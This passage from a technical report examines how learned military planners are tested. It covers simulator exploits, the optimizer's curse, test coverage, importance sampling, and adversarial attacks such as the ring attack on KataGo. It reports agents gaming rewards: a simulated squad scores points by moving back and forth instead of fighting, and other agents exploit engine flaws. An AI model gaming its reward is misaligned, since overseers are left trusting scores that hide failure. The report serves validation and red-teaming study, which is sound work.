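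The researchers tested the northern route only in OpSim. Red, the weaker side, followed a plan people had written in advance, so it did not adapt its defence to the new route. The terrain and equipment were the same in every battle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that in a real operation weather can change how fast units move, estimates of enemy strength will be imperfect and reports may not arrive. Their learned policy also assumed complete knowledge of every Blue unit, which no headquarters has.

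*Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* (Park, Vindiola and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same project, reports that the agent found and exploited weaknesses in the design of the wargame engine. *Peering Through the Fog of War* also mentions "unexpected behaviors in the simulator" but does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the northern route depended on one, such as a flaw in the model of what Red's sensors could see.

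*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a British study by Chance, Pender and colleagues published by NATO, describes a tool called Red Force Response. The tool searches for plans that an enemy might use, so that Blue's planners can prepare for them. In its air scenario, Red is the weaker side and has to stop Blue's armour from capturing two bridges. After 17,587 training episodes, the learned policy won 91 percent of its campaigns in a 200-campaign evaluation, compared with 27 percent for a plan written by a user.

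Those campaigns took place in RET, a simulator of medium detail. Its aircraft and missiles are generic, and it leaves out morale, fatigue, maintenance and fuel. The result is good evidence that training found a much better way to win in RET than the user did, but the study did not test the plan outside simulation. If this tool produces an attack that works only in RET, Blue prepares for a threat that does not exist, which would do fairly little harm. But a commander who used such a plan for friendly troops could lose them.

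In the paper on *AGAMOTTO*, Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute describes a learned policy that scored well without completing its task. He gave a simulated squad of about ten soldiers the task of destroying a similar enemy squad in Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. An ordinary gaming computer ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed. Corbett allowed six hours because he assumed a squad leader would have no longer to plan. The baseline version finished in under four hours and its average reward levelled off at 7.75, but the squad had killed no enemy soldiers and lost none of its own.

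Corbett tried four variants, and the results show how misleading the score can be:

| Training variant | Average reward | Enemy killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

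A tester who ranked the variants by reward would have picked the one with the shorter horizon. The only variant that killed anyone ranked fourth. Its score is not strictly comparable with the others because it had fewer ways to earn points, but one kill and half a loss would have added only 0.2 to it.

Corbett attributes this to training settling too early on a locally good path. Judging by the reward table, that path may have been collecting points for movement. Moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points per decision and moving away lost only 0.0008, so a squad that stepped forward and back again gained points overall. An episode could last 5,000 steps. If the program made one decision per step, advancing slowly throughout would earn up to 10 points. Killing all ten enemy soldiers would earn 9.5, including the bonus for destroying the squad, but would risk losing points for casualties.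 Park and colleagues had warned in 2022 that rewarding enemy losses and penalizing friendly ones can teach an agent to avoid combat.

AGAMOTTO's simulator has gaps too. Its soldiers cannot take cover in buildings or call for artillery, so a squad might win there with tactics that would fail in a real village. Corbett has not yet tested the planner outside simulation, and a study with tactical leaders is still to come.

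### The optimizer's curse

A simulator can make the chosen plan look too good even when nothing deliberately searches for the simulator's errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because the highest estimate tends to belong to an option that was overestimated.

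In their simplest example, quoted in an online article called *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

A planner compares far more than three options. Suppose it produces 1,000 plans, each of which would really win 50 percent of the time. The simulator's error for each plan is independent of the others and follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance that no plan's error is more than z standard deviations above zero is:

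P(largest error ≤ 5z) = Φ(z)^1000

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Φ(3.2) is 0.99931, and raising it to the power of 1,000 gives almost exactly one half, so the largest error is about as likely to be above 3.2 standard deviations as below. Its average is slightly higher, at 3.24, because the largest error is sometimes far above the middle value but rarely far below it. Multiplying this average by the standard deviation of 5 points gives 16.2 points. The top-scoring plan will appear to win about 66 percent of the time, although it is no better than the others.

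The effect is already large in a small search and then grows slowly. The inflation is nearly 8 points with ten plans, about 12.5 with 100, and about 24 with a million. It is smaller if the plans share some of their errors, and falls to about 11 points for 1,000 plans if half the variance of the error is common to all of them. Real differences in quality between the plans also reduce it. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed faulty simulation results but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

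Luck can inflate the winning plan's estimated win rate. If testers simulate each plan only 100 times, luck alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They can easily remove this inflation by running the winner again with fresh random numbers, but that won't remove inflation caused by the simulator's own mistakes.

The calculation also assumes the planner picks from a fixed list. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the plan in whatever direction raises the score, so it can reach errors far larger than any found among 1,000 random plans.

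Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. When the true win rates and the errors both follow bell curves, the correction is:

corrected score = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (simulated score − m)

Here m is the average true win rate of plans of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of those true win rates, and σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's error. Suppose m is 50 percent and τ is 5 points. A conventional plan scores 62 percent in a part of the simulator that testers have validated well, where σ is 2 points. An unorthodox plan scores 66 percent in a part they have not validated, where they estimate σ at 10 points. The corrected scores are about 60 percent for the conventional plan and 53 percent for the unorthodox one, so the conventional plan is the better choice.

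The weakness of this correction is the testers' choice of 10 points for σ. If they had chosen 3, the unorthodox plan would have come out ahead, at almost 62. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, questions where the probabilities for such a correction would come from. For the unorthodox plan, no live data could supply them. The slides suggest looking for an option that is good enough and robust to error instead of the one with the highest estimate. A commander would still have to judge how wrong the simulator might be about each plan.

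### Remedies and their limits

Testers can score the winning plan in a second simulator. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, the plan that appeared to win 66 percent of the time should now win about 50 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the plan will still win about 58 percent on average. Correlation is likely because both simulators may use the same outcome tables or records of past exercises, and a more detailed simulator may contain mistakes carried over from a simpler one.

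The second simulator also loses its value if testers use it to choose a plan. Suppose they take the 20 plans that scored highest in the first simulator, out of the 1,000 equally good ones, and keep the one that scores highest in the second. Even if the two simulators' errors are independent, that plan's second score will be about 9 points too high. Testers need to pick the plan first and use the second simulator only to measure it.

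Chance and colleagues trained policies in both RET and Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulator. They describe RET as a companion to richer tools of this kind. They used the commercial simulator for a different scenario, the defence of a coast, so neither result can be used to check the other. RET's speed is one reason to train in it. Training ran at 735 steps a second in RET and 85 in the commercial simulator, although part of the difference came from running many more copies of RET at once.

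Developers can also vary the numbers they are unsure about. If nobody knows whether the bridge can carry 40 or 60 vehicles an hour, half the training battles can use 40 and half can use 60. A plan that wins 90 percent of the time at the higher figure and 20 percent at the lower will then average 55 percent, and training will favour a plan that wins 70 percent at both. Park and colleagues expect such variation to produce more adaptable agents. But developers can vary only what the simulator contains. Soldiers in AGAMOTTO's simulator cannot take cover in buildings, so developers cannot vary how much protection a building gives.

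A different approach is to subtract points when a plan leaves the conditions in which people have validated the simulator:

training score = simulated score − λ × distance from validated conditions

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Chance and colleagues used a simple geographical penalty in their coastal scenario. A unit lost 10 points if it strayed more than two degrees of latitude or longitude from Red's starting positions, which kept the aircraft in the relevant area. Distance from validated conditions is much harder to define than geographical distance. Each of the brigade's forty movements might be ordinary while the sequence is unlike anything in the records. A λ large enough to prevent exploits may also prevent the discoveries that made exploration worthwhile.

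Corbett's proposed remedy for slow training involves a similar trade-off. It would start from the squad leader's own plan and give extra weight to the leader's actions that score well. This might keep the learned policy closer to situations that people understand, but Corbett has not tested it. Park and colleagues decided against imitating an expert because it could have stopped the program from finding unexpected solutions.

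Experts can watch recordings of the winning runs and may notice exploits such as a tank driving through a wall. Chance and colleagues built a playback tool and mapped where each unit spent its time. The maps showed Red's fighters gathering in the southwest. Blue aircraft were flying there to destroy a satellite ground station, and Red did better when the station survived and kept supplying information. Examining the runs rather than the score produced this explanation, which makes military sense.

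The playback also showed Red's aircraft waiting at the maximum range of Blue's air defences until they could all attack together. An air force officer might approve of this tactic without knowing that RET models a weapon's maximum range as a sphere of fixed radius. Over 40 million training steps, the policy could learn exactly where the edge was. A real crew would have to estimate an enemy missile's range, which would vary with the conditions. The inspection therefore needs both someone who knows air tactics and someone who knows the simulator's code. They could blur the edge of the sphere by a few kilometres and see whether the win rate collapses.

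Testers can run live experiments outside the simulator without staging the whole battle. If the plan depends on getting 60 vehicles an hour across the bridge, a company can drive across it for a morning while someone counts the vehicles. Testers can find the assumption that most affects the simulated win rate and check it first. The Defense Science Board, whose advice the Department of Defense quotes, recommends simulating thousands of cases and then checking that real-world behaviour matches the simulations at the extremes. Developers of air-combat software have flown learned policies in a real aircraft.

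A trial on the bridge cannot show whether defenders under fire would notice a feint or how they would respond. An exercise with a live opposing force gives better evidence, although its soldiers know that nobody is trying to kill them. A plan may also depend on a combination of effects that look right individually but may be wrong together.

### Using the agent to test the simulator

A learned policy is a good tester of simulators because of the same behaviour that makes it hard to trust. Programmers usually try sensible plans, so they rarely reach the situations in which a simulator breaks. A learned policy starts with random moves and may play a million battles. Park and colleagues say that their agent's exploits played an "unexpected but significant role" in strengthening the wargame engine, and they propose using reinforcement learning to test other defence systems during development.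 On this view, finding an exploit in the laboratory is a success, because engineers can repair the simulator and train the policy again.

The method depends on someone recognising the exploit. A vehicle that drives through another is obviously a fault, but a route that exploits a sensor model slightly too weak in the north looks clever. Each repair also changes what training finds next, so engineers may have to repeat the cycle many times. If a round turns up nothing new, they may only have missed an exploit.

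Training also reveals only the simulator errors that help the agent win. If the simulator makes night attacks much harder than they really are, the agent will try a few, lose, and stop using them. Engineers will see no suspicious victories to investigate, and a good plan may be lost. To find such errors, testers have to try parts of some plans that score badly in the simulator out in the field.

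## How much of the range of situations tests can cover

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would have to choose which battles to run, because they don't have time to run them all. A brigade might cross a river by day or at night, in rain or after a dry month, against defenders who are dug in or already leaving. A plan that works in one of these cases can fail in another.

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests represents. Code coverage is the share of a program's source code that runs during a test. The Department of Defense points out in its guidebook on autonomous systems that high code coverage does not necessarily mean testers have examined the whole system adequately. High code coverage means almost nothing for a learned policy, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers. The same few lines of code multiply and add those numbers in every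 situation, so a test of one battle on a sunny morning can run every line.

### Billions of combinations

Suppose testers describe the crossing by 20 factors, such as the speed of the current, the visibility and the number of defenders, and allow each factor three levels. The number of combinations is:

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

DARPA's SCEPTER might need 17 seconds to simulate a two-day battle. At that speed, one computer would take about 1,900 years to run each combination of the 20 factors once. A single run of each would also show little, since chance affects who wins. Twenty factors is a small number, given that the Department of Defense names ten for weather alone. The department expects that an autonomous system may encounter billions to trillions of combinations.

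Three million simulated battles would cover less than 0.1 percent of the 3.5 billion combinations. This figure exaggerates the gap in coverage, because some combinations are impossible, such as thick ice in a heatwave, and many others differ only in ways that do not affect the plan. Testers mainly want to cover situations that are likely or that would be disastrous, and they cannot judge whether they have done so from the number of combinations tested.

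### Covering every pair of factors

Combinatorial test designs reduce the number of tests by assuming that most failures come from one factor or from a few factors acting together. The simplest kind covers every pair of values at least once. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | River | Light | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
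| 1 | Low | Day | In the town |
| 2 | Low | Night | On the bank |
| 3 | High | Day | On the bank |
| 4 | High | Night | In the town |

The savings grow quickly with more factors. Twenty factors with three levels each have 1,710 pairs of values, and each test covers 190 of them, so about 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Fewer than 100 tests can cover all 30,780 triples. A computer running SCEPTER's two-day battles could run those tests in half an hour.

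If the plan fails only when the river is high, it is night and the defenders are on the bank, none of the four tests in the table will reveal the failure. Tests that covered every combination of three values would catch it, but could still miss failures that need four factors. The 20 factors have 392,445 sets of four values, and 20 tests contain at most a quarter of them.

The designs also omit any value between the chosen levels, and they describe a battle by its starting conditions. A failure that occurs only if the third feint arrives before the second depends on the order of events during the battle, so even testing every pair or triple of starting values might miss it. The Department of Defense cautions in its AI guidebook that these designs may not be enough to describe the range of a learned system's behaviour.

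### Estimating results between tested points

Design of experiments is an older and more ambitious method. Testers choose a limited set of conditions, measure the result at each, and fit an equation that predicts the results everywhere else. For two factors, the equation might be:

win rate = b₀ + b₁ × current + b₂ × defenders + b₁₂ × current × defenders

The testers estimate the four b values from their data. The last term lets a strong current matter more when there are more defenders.

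For example, testers might try a river crossing with the current at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres per second, hold everything else constant, and find win rates of 80, 76, 72 and 68 percent. These results lie on a straight line, which predicts a win rate of 74 percent at 1.25 metres per second. That would be a sensible prediction for a ferry or a gun. But a learned policy might switch to a different order of crossing whenever its sensors measure a current between 1.2 and 1.3, and lose most of those battles. None of the four tests falls in that range, and because the results fit the line so well, the testers would report very little uncertainty about the prediction.

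Testers use the variation in results at the tested points to estimate the largest error in their predictions between those points. A sudden jump in the system's behaviour can make the actual error larger than that estimate. The Department of Defense therefore warns that this method tends to overstate how predictable learned systems are and to miss their worst behaviour.

When a system's failures are scattered across the range of situations, success at the extremes is little evidence of success in between. Engineers often test equipment at its extremes because they expect a vehicle that can ford the strongest current to ford a weaker one, but a system with scattered failures could succeed in the strongest current and fail in a weaker one. Random tests can miss these failures too. If the failures occupy 2 percent of the range, in many narrow slivers, thirty randomly placed tests would miss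 all of them 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

The department's two guidebooks differ in emphasis. The autonomous systems guidebook notes that department regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, which include design of experiments, and calls coverage the most important challenge these techniques can address. It also recommends software that looks for places where a model's output changes rapidly, so that testers can add tests there. Such software could locate the edges of the gap at 1.2 to 1.3 metres per second once a test fell near it. Testers can follow both guidebooks by using design of experiments to estimate average performance, as the AI guidebook allows, and looking for the worst cases separately.

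### What a clean record proves

Testers who do not trust an equation to fill in the gaps can draw situations at random and count failures. The 3/n rule for breaches of a fuel limit applies to any other failure too. It comes from the chance that n independent runs all succeed, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each fails with probability p. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

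(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 randomly sampled test runs without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound does not depend on how many factors there are, which makes random sampling attractive when there are billions of combinations.

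Stricter standards require more test runs. To support a requirement of no more than one failure in a million, testers need about three million runs without a failure. That would take one computer about 600 days at 17 seconds a run, and a brigade fighting one practice battle a day would need more than 8,000 years. If a single failure occurs, testers need about 4.7 million runs. The slides for *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) say that reaching aeroplane-level safety would take roughly five years of simulation, with 16 simulations running in parallel.

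The bound holds only if the runs are independent, situations occur about as often in testing as they will in service, the system stays the same, and testers recognise every failure. The last condition is the hardest to meet when experts cannot judge a plan, so testers may have to settle for a bound on something they can observe, such as the loss of a whole company.

An adaptive enemy breaks the assumptions about independence and frequency. Suppose the planner always sends its engineers to any ford the defenders leave open. In 3,000 random battles, the defenders never left the eastern ford open and shelled it an hour later. An enemy who notices the habit can do so in every battle, and the failure that was rarer than one in 1,000 becomes almost certain. The test results were accurate for the simulated enemy, but more random runs against that enemy would only tighten a bound that no longer applies.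 Testers need to look for such habits directly and state the enemy behaviour on which any failure rate is based.

### Situations that the system itself creates

Choosing test situations is harder for a system with novel tactics than for a gun, because the system's own decisions determine which situations arise. For example, a planner that commits its reserve in the first hour must plan the rest of the battle without one.

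Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, define the probability of failure over a whole run instead of a single moment. With a planner in the loop, the probability of a particular run is:

P(run) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s₀ is the starting situation, π(a₀ | s₀) is the chance that the learned policy chooses action a₀ there, and P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the chance that s₁ follows. Because the policy appears at every step, two planners that start from the same position on the same river can end up facing quite different battles.

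Even if the planner has only a 10 percent chance of departing from doctrine at each of its forty movements, independently of the others, the chance that it follows the doctrinal sequence to the end is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. Tests based on doctrine may therefore cover its first few decisions well but its later ones hardly at all.

For example, suppose a brigade commits its whole reserve in 1 percent of doctrine-based exercise runs, but the new planner does so in 40 percent of its operations. Then only ten of a thousand exercise runs cover that situation. If the planner makes no mistakes in the thousand runs, the 3/n rule seems to put its failure rate below 0.3 percent. But ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent when the whole reserve is committed (by the exact formula, since 3/n is a little too high for so few runs). Since the planner does this in 40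 percent of its operations, its overall failure rate could be more than 10 percent.

Testers would need 300 clean runs without a reserve to bring the limit for that situation down to 1 percent, and they would have to hold 30,000 more of the same exercises to get them. Staging 300 runs that begin with the reserve already committed would cost far less, but testers would have to know to stage that situation.

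Richard and colleagues describe a related difficulty with agents built on language models. Testers need clear enough limits on the range of behaviour for a sample to represent the whole, though they don't need a list of every possible behaviour. Agents meet this condition less well because they choose which sources to consult and each output becomes the next input. A self-play planner need not choose its sources, but its early choices also shape its later inputs.

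The range of situations is even harder to cover when the system only recommends movements, because people can reject some of them. A commander might accept the planner's first twenty movements and reject the next one. The planner then has to continue from a position that neither it nor people following doctrine would have reached alone. Test runs in which every recommendation is accepted will never include this position, and neither will exercises run entirely by people.

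### Sampling from the system's own battles

The most direct remedy is to run the planner through thousands of simulated battles, record the situations it gets into, and test it in those situations. This would show that it often fights without a reserve. The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach for autonomous systems. Testers first run large batches of fast, less accurate simulations, then use the results to choose a few conditions for slower, more accurate tests. They skip conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, because testing those adds little evidence. If the two kinds of test disagree, the usual cause is a flaw in the faster simulation, which engineers should fix before repeating the batch.

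Testing a system by repeating whole battles can be wasteful. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) compared ordinary repeated runs of language-model agents with a method that branches off from existing runs by giving the agent different user responses. Each additional ordinary run tended to increase coverage by less, while adding branches revealed failures in tasks where earlier tests had found none.

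The evidence comes from conversations with simulated users, but the idea suits a war simulator well. Testers could save a battle after twenty hours, when the feints have finished, and continue it ten times with different enemy reactions. They should not count these as ten independent runs in the 3/n formula, because all ten share the first twenty hours.

Simulator errors also distort this sample. If the simulated defenders fall for feints too easily, the tests will mostly cover advances against an undefended bank. Retraining changes the planner's behavior, so testers have to collect new situations after each major update.

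### Giving rare runs more weight

Testers can also reuse the thousand exercises by counting each run according to how common its situation will be in service:

weight = share of operations / share of test runs

Each run without a reserve gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.01 = 40, and each of the others gets 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.61. Suppose the system fails in two of the ten runs without a reserve and in ten of the other 990. The unweighted failure rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. The weighted rate is (2 × 40 + 10 × 0.61) / 1,000, or about 8.6 percent.

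The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. One more failure among the ten runs would raise the estimate by 4 percentage points. A standard measure of the information in weighted data is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 61, so the thousand exercises provide about as much information as 61 runs drawn from the system's own operations. If the exercises had never included a brigade without a reserve, no weighting could have corrected for the omission.

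Importance sampling creates rare situations on purpose and then reduces their weight in the results. Suppose enemy shells hit both of a brigade's bridges within an hour in one battle out of 10,000, and the plan fails in 30 percent of those battles. Plain random simulation would produce one such failure in about 33,000 runs. Testers can instead simulate hits on both bridges in each of 1,000 runs, see about 300 failures, and multiply that failure rate by 1/10,000 to get three failures per 100,000 battles.

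This is one of three tasks that *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The methods are now established enough to have a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, which speakers at a programming conference presented as new in July 2025. It covers both sampling methods and reachability analysis, which calculates every situation a system could reach from a given start. Where that calculation is feasible, it covers every possible run at once. For the brigade, it could show how far each vehicle might have travelled by noon, but the set of everything a thinking enemy might have done by then would be too large to be of much use.

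The abstract of the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses aircraft collision avoidance as its case study. This problem is much easier to cover with tests than war is, because a few numbers describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and neither pilot is trying to cause a collision.

Long sequences of decisions make failure probabilities hard to estimate even without an enemy. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to systems with many possible situations and long horizons. One reason is that each simulated run's weight is the product of a factor from every step. If each of forty steps contributes a factor of 1.25, the run's weight is about 7,500, and that run can dominate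 the estimate. The paper proposes an adaptive algorithm that chooses what to simulate next based on the current situation.

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV describes a practical sequence in which testers find the region where failures are likely, concentrate their tests there, and then calculate a statistical limit on the failure rate. The danger is that they concentrate on the wrong region. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several methods for generating tests, with 10,000 test cases per method and 20 repetitions. One of the tasks was Cart Pole, in which a learned policy balances a pole on a moving cart. A method that concentrated on a few regions found many failures but missed a group that occurred when the cart was stationary to the left of centre. Adding more tests hardly helped, because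 the method kept placing them in the same regions. The researchers could see the gap because Cart Pole is simple enough to map, which nobody has done for a brigade attack.

Importance sampling also requires knowing how common each situation is. Maintenance records can supply the chance that a bridge-laying vehicle breaks down. The chance that enemy gunners aim at both bridges depends on what they think the brigade will do, and may rise after they have watched the brigade cross once. The figure of one in 10,000 would then be a guess, and any error in it would throw off the final estimate by the same factor. Testers could report that the plan fails 30 percent of the time when both bridges are hit, and leave intelligence officers to judge how likely the enemy is to hit both.

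### Varying conditions at random

Developers can vary uncertain values during training, and the Department of Defense recommends the same technique, called domain randomisation, for testing. Testers do not need exact probabilities because software draws many different conditions from wide ranges. It varies the surroundings, such as light and terrain, and properties of the system's own equipment, such as sensor noise. It can produce unusual scenarios that a person writing them by hand would overlook.

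Someone still has to choose the ranges, and the department warns that unrealistic ranges or hidden biases in the draw can skew the results. Random draws also rarely produce several extreme conditions together. If a plan fails only when five independent factors are all in the top tenth of their ranges, the draw will include that case on average once in 100,000 runs.

### Measuring the variety of whole battles

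A list of starting conditions can make a set of tests look more varied than it is. Testers might change the weather in a hundred ways and watch the planner win each time by the same move to the north. They can detect this by measuring how varied the resulting battles were.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes one way to do it, using simulated parking, a self-driving car and a humanoid robot. The researchers recorded the path of each failed run, such as a car's position over time, reduced the recordings to a few main dimensions, and had a program group similar ones into clusters. They then counted how many clusters contained any runs and calculated how evenly the runs were spread among them. The usual measure of evenness is entropy:

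H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs in cluster i. If 100 battles fall into four clusters of 25, the entropy is 2 bits. If 97 are in one cluster and the other three hold one each, all four clusters are still occupied but the entropy falls to 0.24 bits.

Selecting tests for variety can greatly increase the range of situations they cover, but it doesn't always. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, tests chosen this way for the video game Space Invaders produced 30.7 unique observations per test case, compared with 2.3 for a selection of the 2,500 top-ranked cases. In Breakout, another game, the top-ranked selection covered slightly more. Unique observations are only a rough guide to what matters, because two screens can differ in one unimportant pixel, while two battles with identical movements can differ in whether the artillery has ammunition left. Officers who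 know the mission should therefore help choose what the program compares when it selects tests.

These measures count the kinds of battle that tests have produced, but coverage also depends on the kinds they have missed. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate can partly account for those. If 60 of 1,000 independent battles are each the only one in their cluster, roughly 6 percent of future battles will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. Testers could keep running battles until that figure is acceptably low. The estimate assumes that future battles come from the same source as past ones, so it does not cover an enemy who changes tactics.

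Testers can also raise coverage by narrowing the system's proposed conditions of use. Fixing six of the 20 factors, for example by allowing the planner only one river and one season, cuts the combinations from 3.5 billion to fewer than five million. Richard and colleagues likewise think that evidence can support claims about a bounded set of missions even when it cannot support broader claims. But the planner's decisions can still lead to unfamiliar situations after a battle starts within those limits. An army could also forbid the planner to commit the reserve in the first hour. That would keep it closer to situations covered by ordinary exercises, but would also rule out the plan that beat the manual.

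## Red-teaming by people and by trained opponents

A planner's average win rate over thousands of simulated battles poorly predicts how it will perform against an enemy that has studied its behavior. Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for situations in which a system fails. Testers use it to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

### What a well-informed enemy can gain

Suppose the brigade can cross the river at a bridge or at a ford, and the defenders have enough troops to hold only one of them in strength. Each side has to choose before it knows the other's choice. The brigade's chance of taking the town depends on both:

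| | Defenders at the bridge | Defenders at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade crosses at the bridge | 30% | 90% |
| Brigade crosses at the ford | 80% | 40% |

If the brigade takes the bridge with probability p, it wins 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) of its battles against defenders at the bridge and 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) against defenders at the ford. Both rates are 60 percent when p is 0.4. With any other p, one of them is below 60 percent, so 60 percent is the most the brigade can guarantee, which game theorists call the value of the game.

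The exploitability of a learned policy π is the most that an opponent can gain, compared with that value, by responding to π as well as possible:

exploitability(π) = v − min W(π, e)

Here v is the value of the game, W(π, e) is the policy's win rate against enemy plan e, and "min" means the lowest such rate across enemy plans. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs for card games, defines the same quantity from the opponent's side.

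Now suppose the simulated defenders hold the ford in 80 percent of the test battles, perhaps because the army's old exercises were like that. Three policies compare as follows:

| Learned policy | Win rate in the tests | Win rate against the best response | Exploitability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the bridge | 78% | 30% | 30 |
| Bridge 7 times in 10 | 69% | 45% | 15 |
| Bridge 4 times in 10 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

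A tester who ranked the policies by test results would pick the one that always takes the bridge. An enemy who had watched it a few times would move to the bridge, and the policy's win rate would fall from 78 percent to 30 percent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns generally that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

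The last policy is hard to exploit, but it gives up 18 points against defenders who really do prefer the ford, and a commander with good intelligence might reasonably want those points. It also protects the brigade only while the day's choice stays secret. If the defenders learn that the brigade is heading for the ford, its chance of success drops to 40 percent, even if the software chose at random.

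Computers can calculate exploitability exactly only for small games. The card game in *StratFormer* has 936 situations that a player can tell apart, while Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) measured the exploitability of several search methods, including that of the Stratego program Ataraxos, but on miniature games such as Battleship on a two-by-two board. For larger games, the evidence often comes from matches with people. Sokota and colleagues also built a version of Ataraxos for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, and it won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. This is good evidence of strength against people, but a program trained specifically to beat Ataraxos might do better.

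Researchers can train such an opponent by freezing the system and letting a second program practise against it. The second program's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might gain more. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore uses three opponents built by different methods and reports the largest gain. Training can take little compute, since a frozen system is a fixed target. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a small network was enough to learn responses to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker.

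Solly became harder to exploit as it played more games against itself, but self-play does not always have that effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained exploiters beat agents for the fighting game Street Fighter in 91 to 96 percent of matches. Agents trained in a league, the method used to train AlphaStar, lost 94 percent of their matches. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

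### The attacks on KataGo

The clearest evidence that a very strong system can be highly exploitable comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, which was released in 2019 and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the study. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

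The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Their program started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. A program that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever their program's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search further ahead.

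The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules. Training this opponent took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, which defeated this opponent completely, and repeated the training. The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training this one took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

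KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. At that setting, the ring attack beat it in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs beat the attacking program. It won by exploiting a specific blind spot in KataGo, which an ordinary ranking of Go strength would not have revealed. KataGo's win estimates were no useful warning either. They typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A commander could not count on an AI planner's stated confidence to reveal a similar flaw.

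One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. The same player won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacking program did much worse against systems it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but people have since used ring attacks to beat both. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

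### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the flaw. Newly trained attackers got through all three:

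| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
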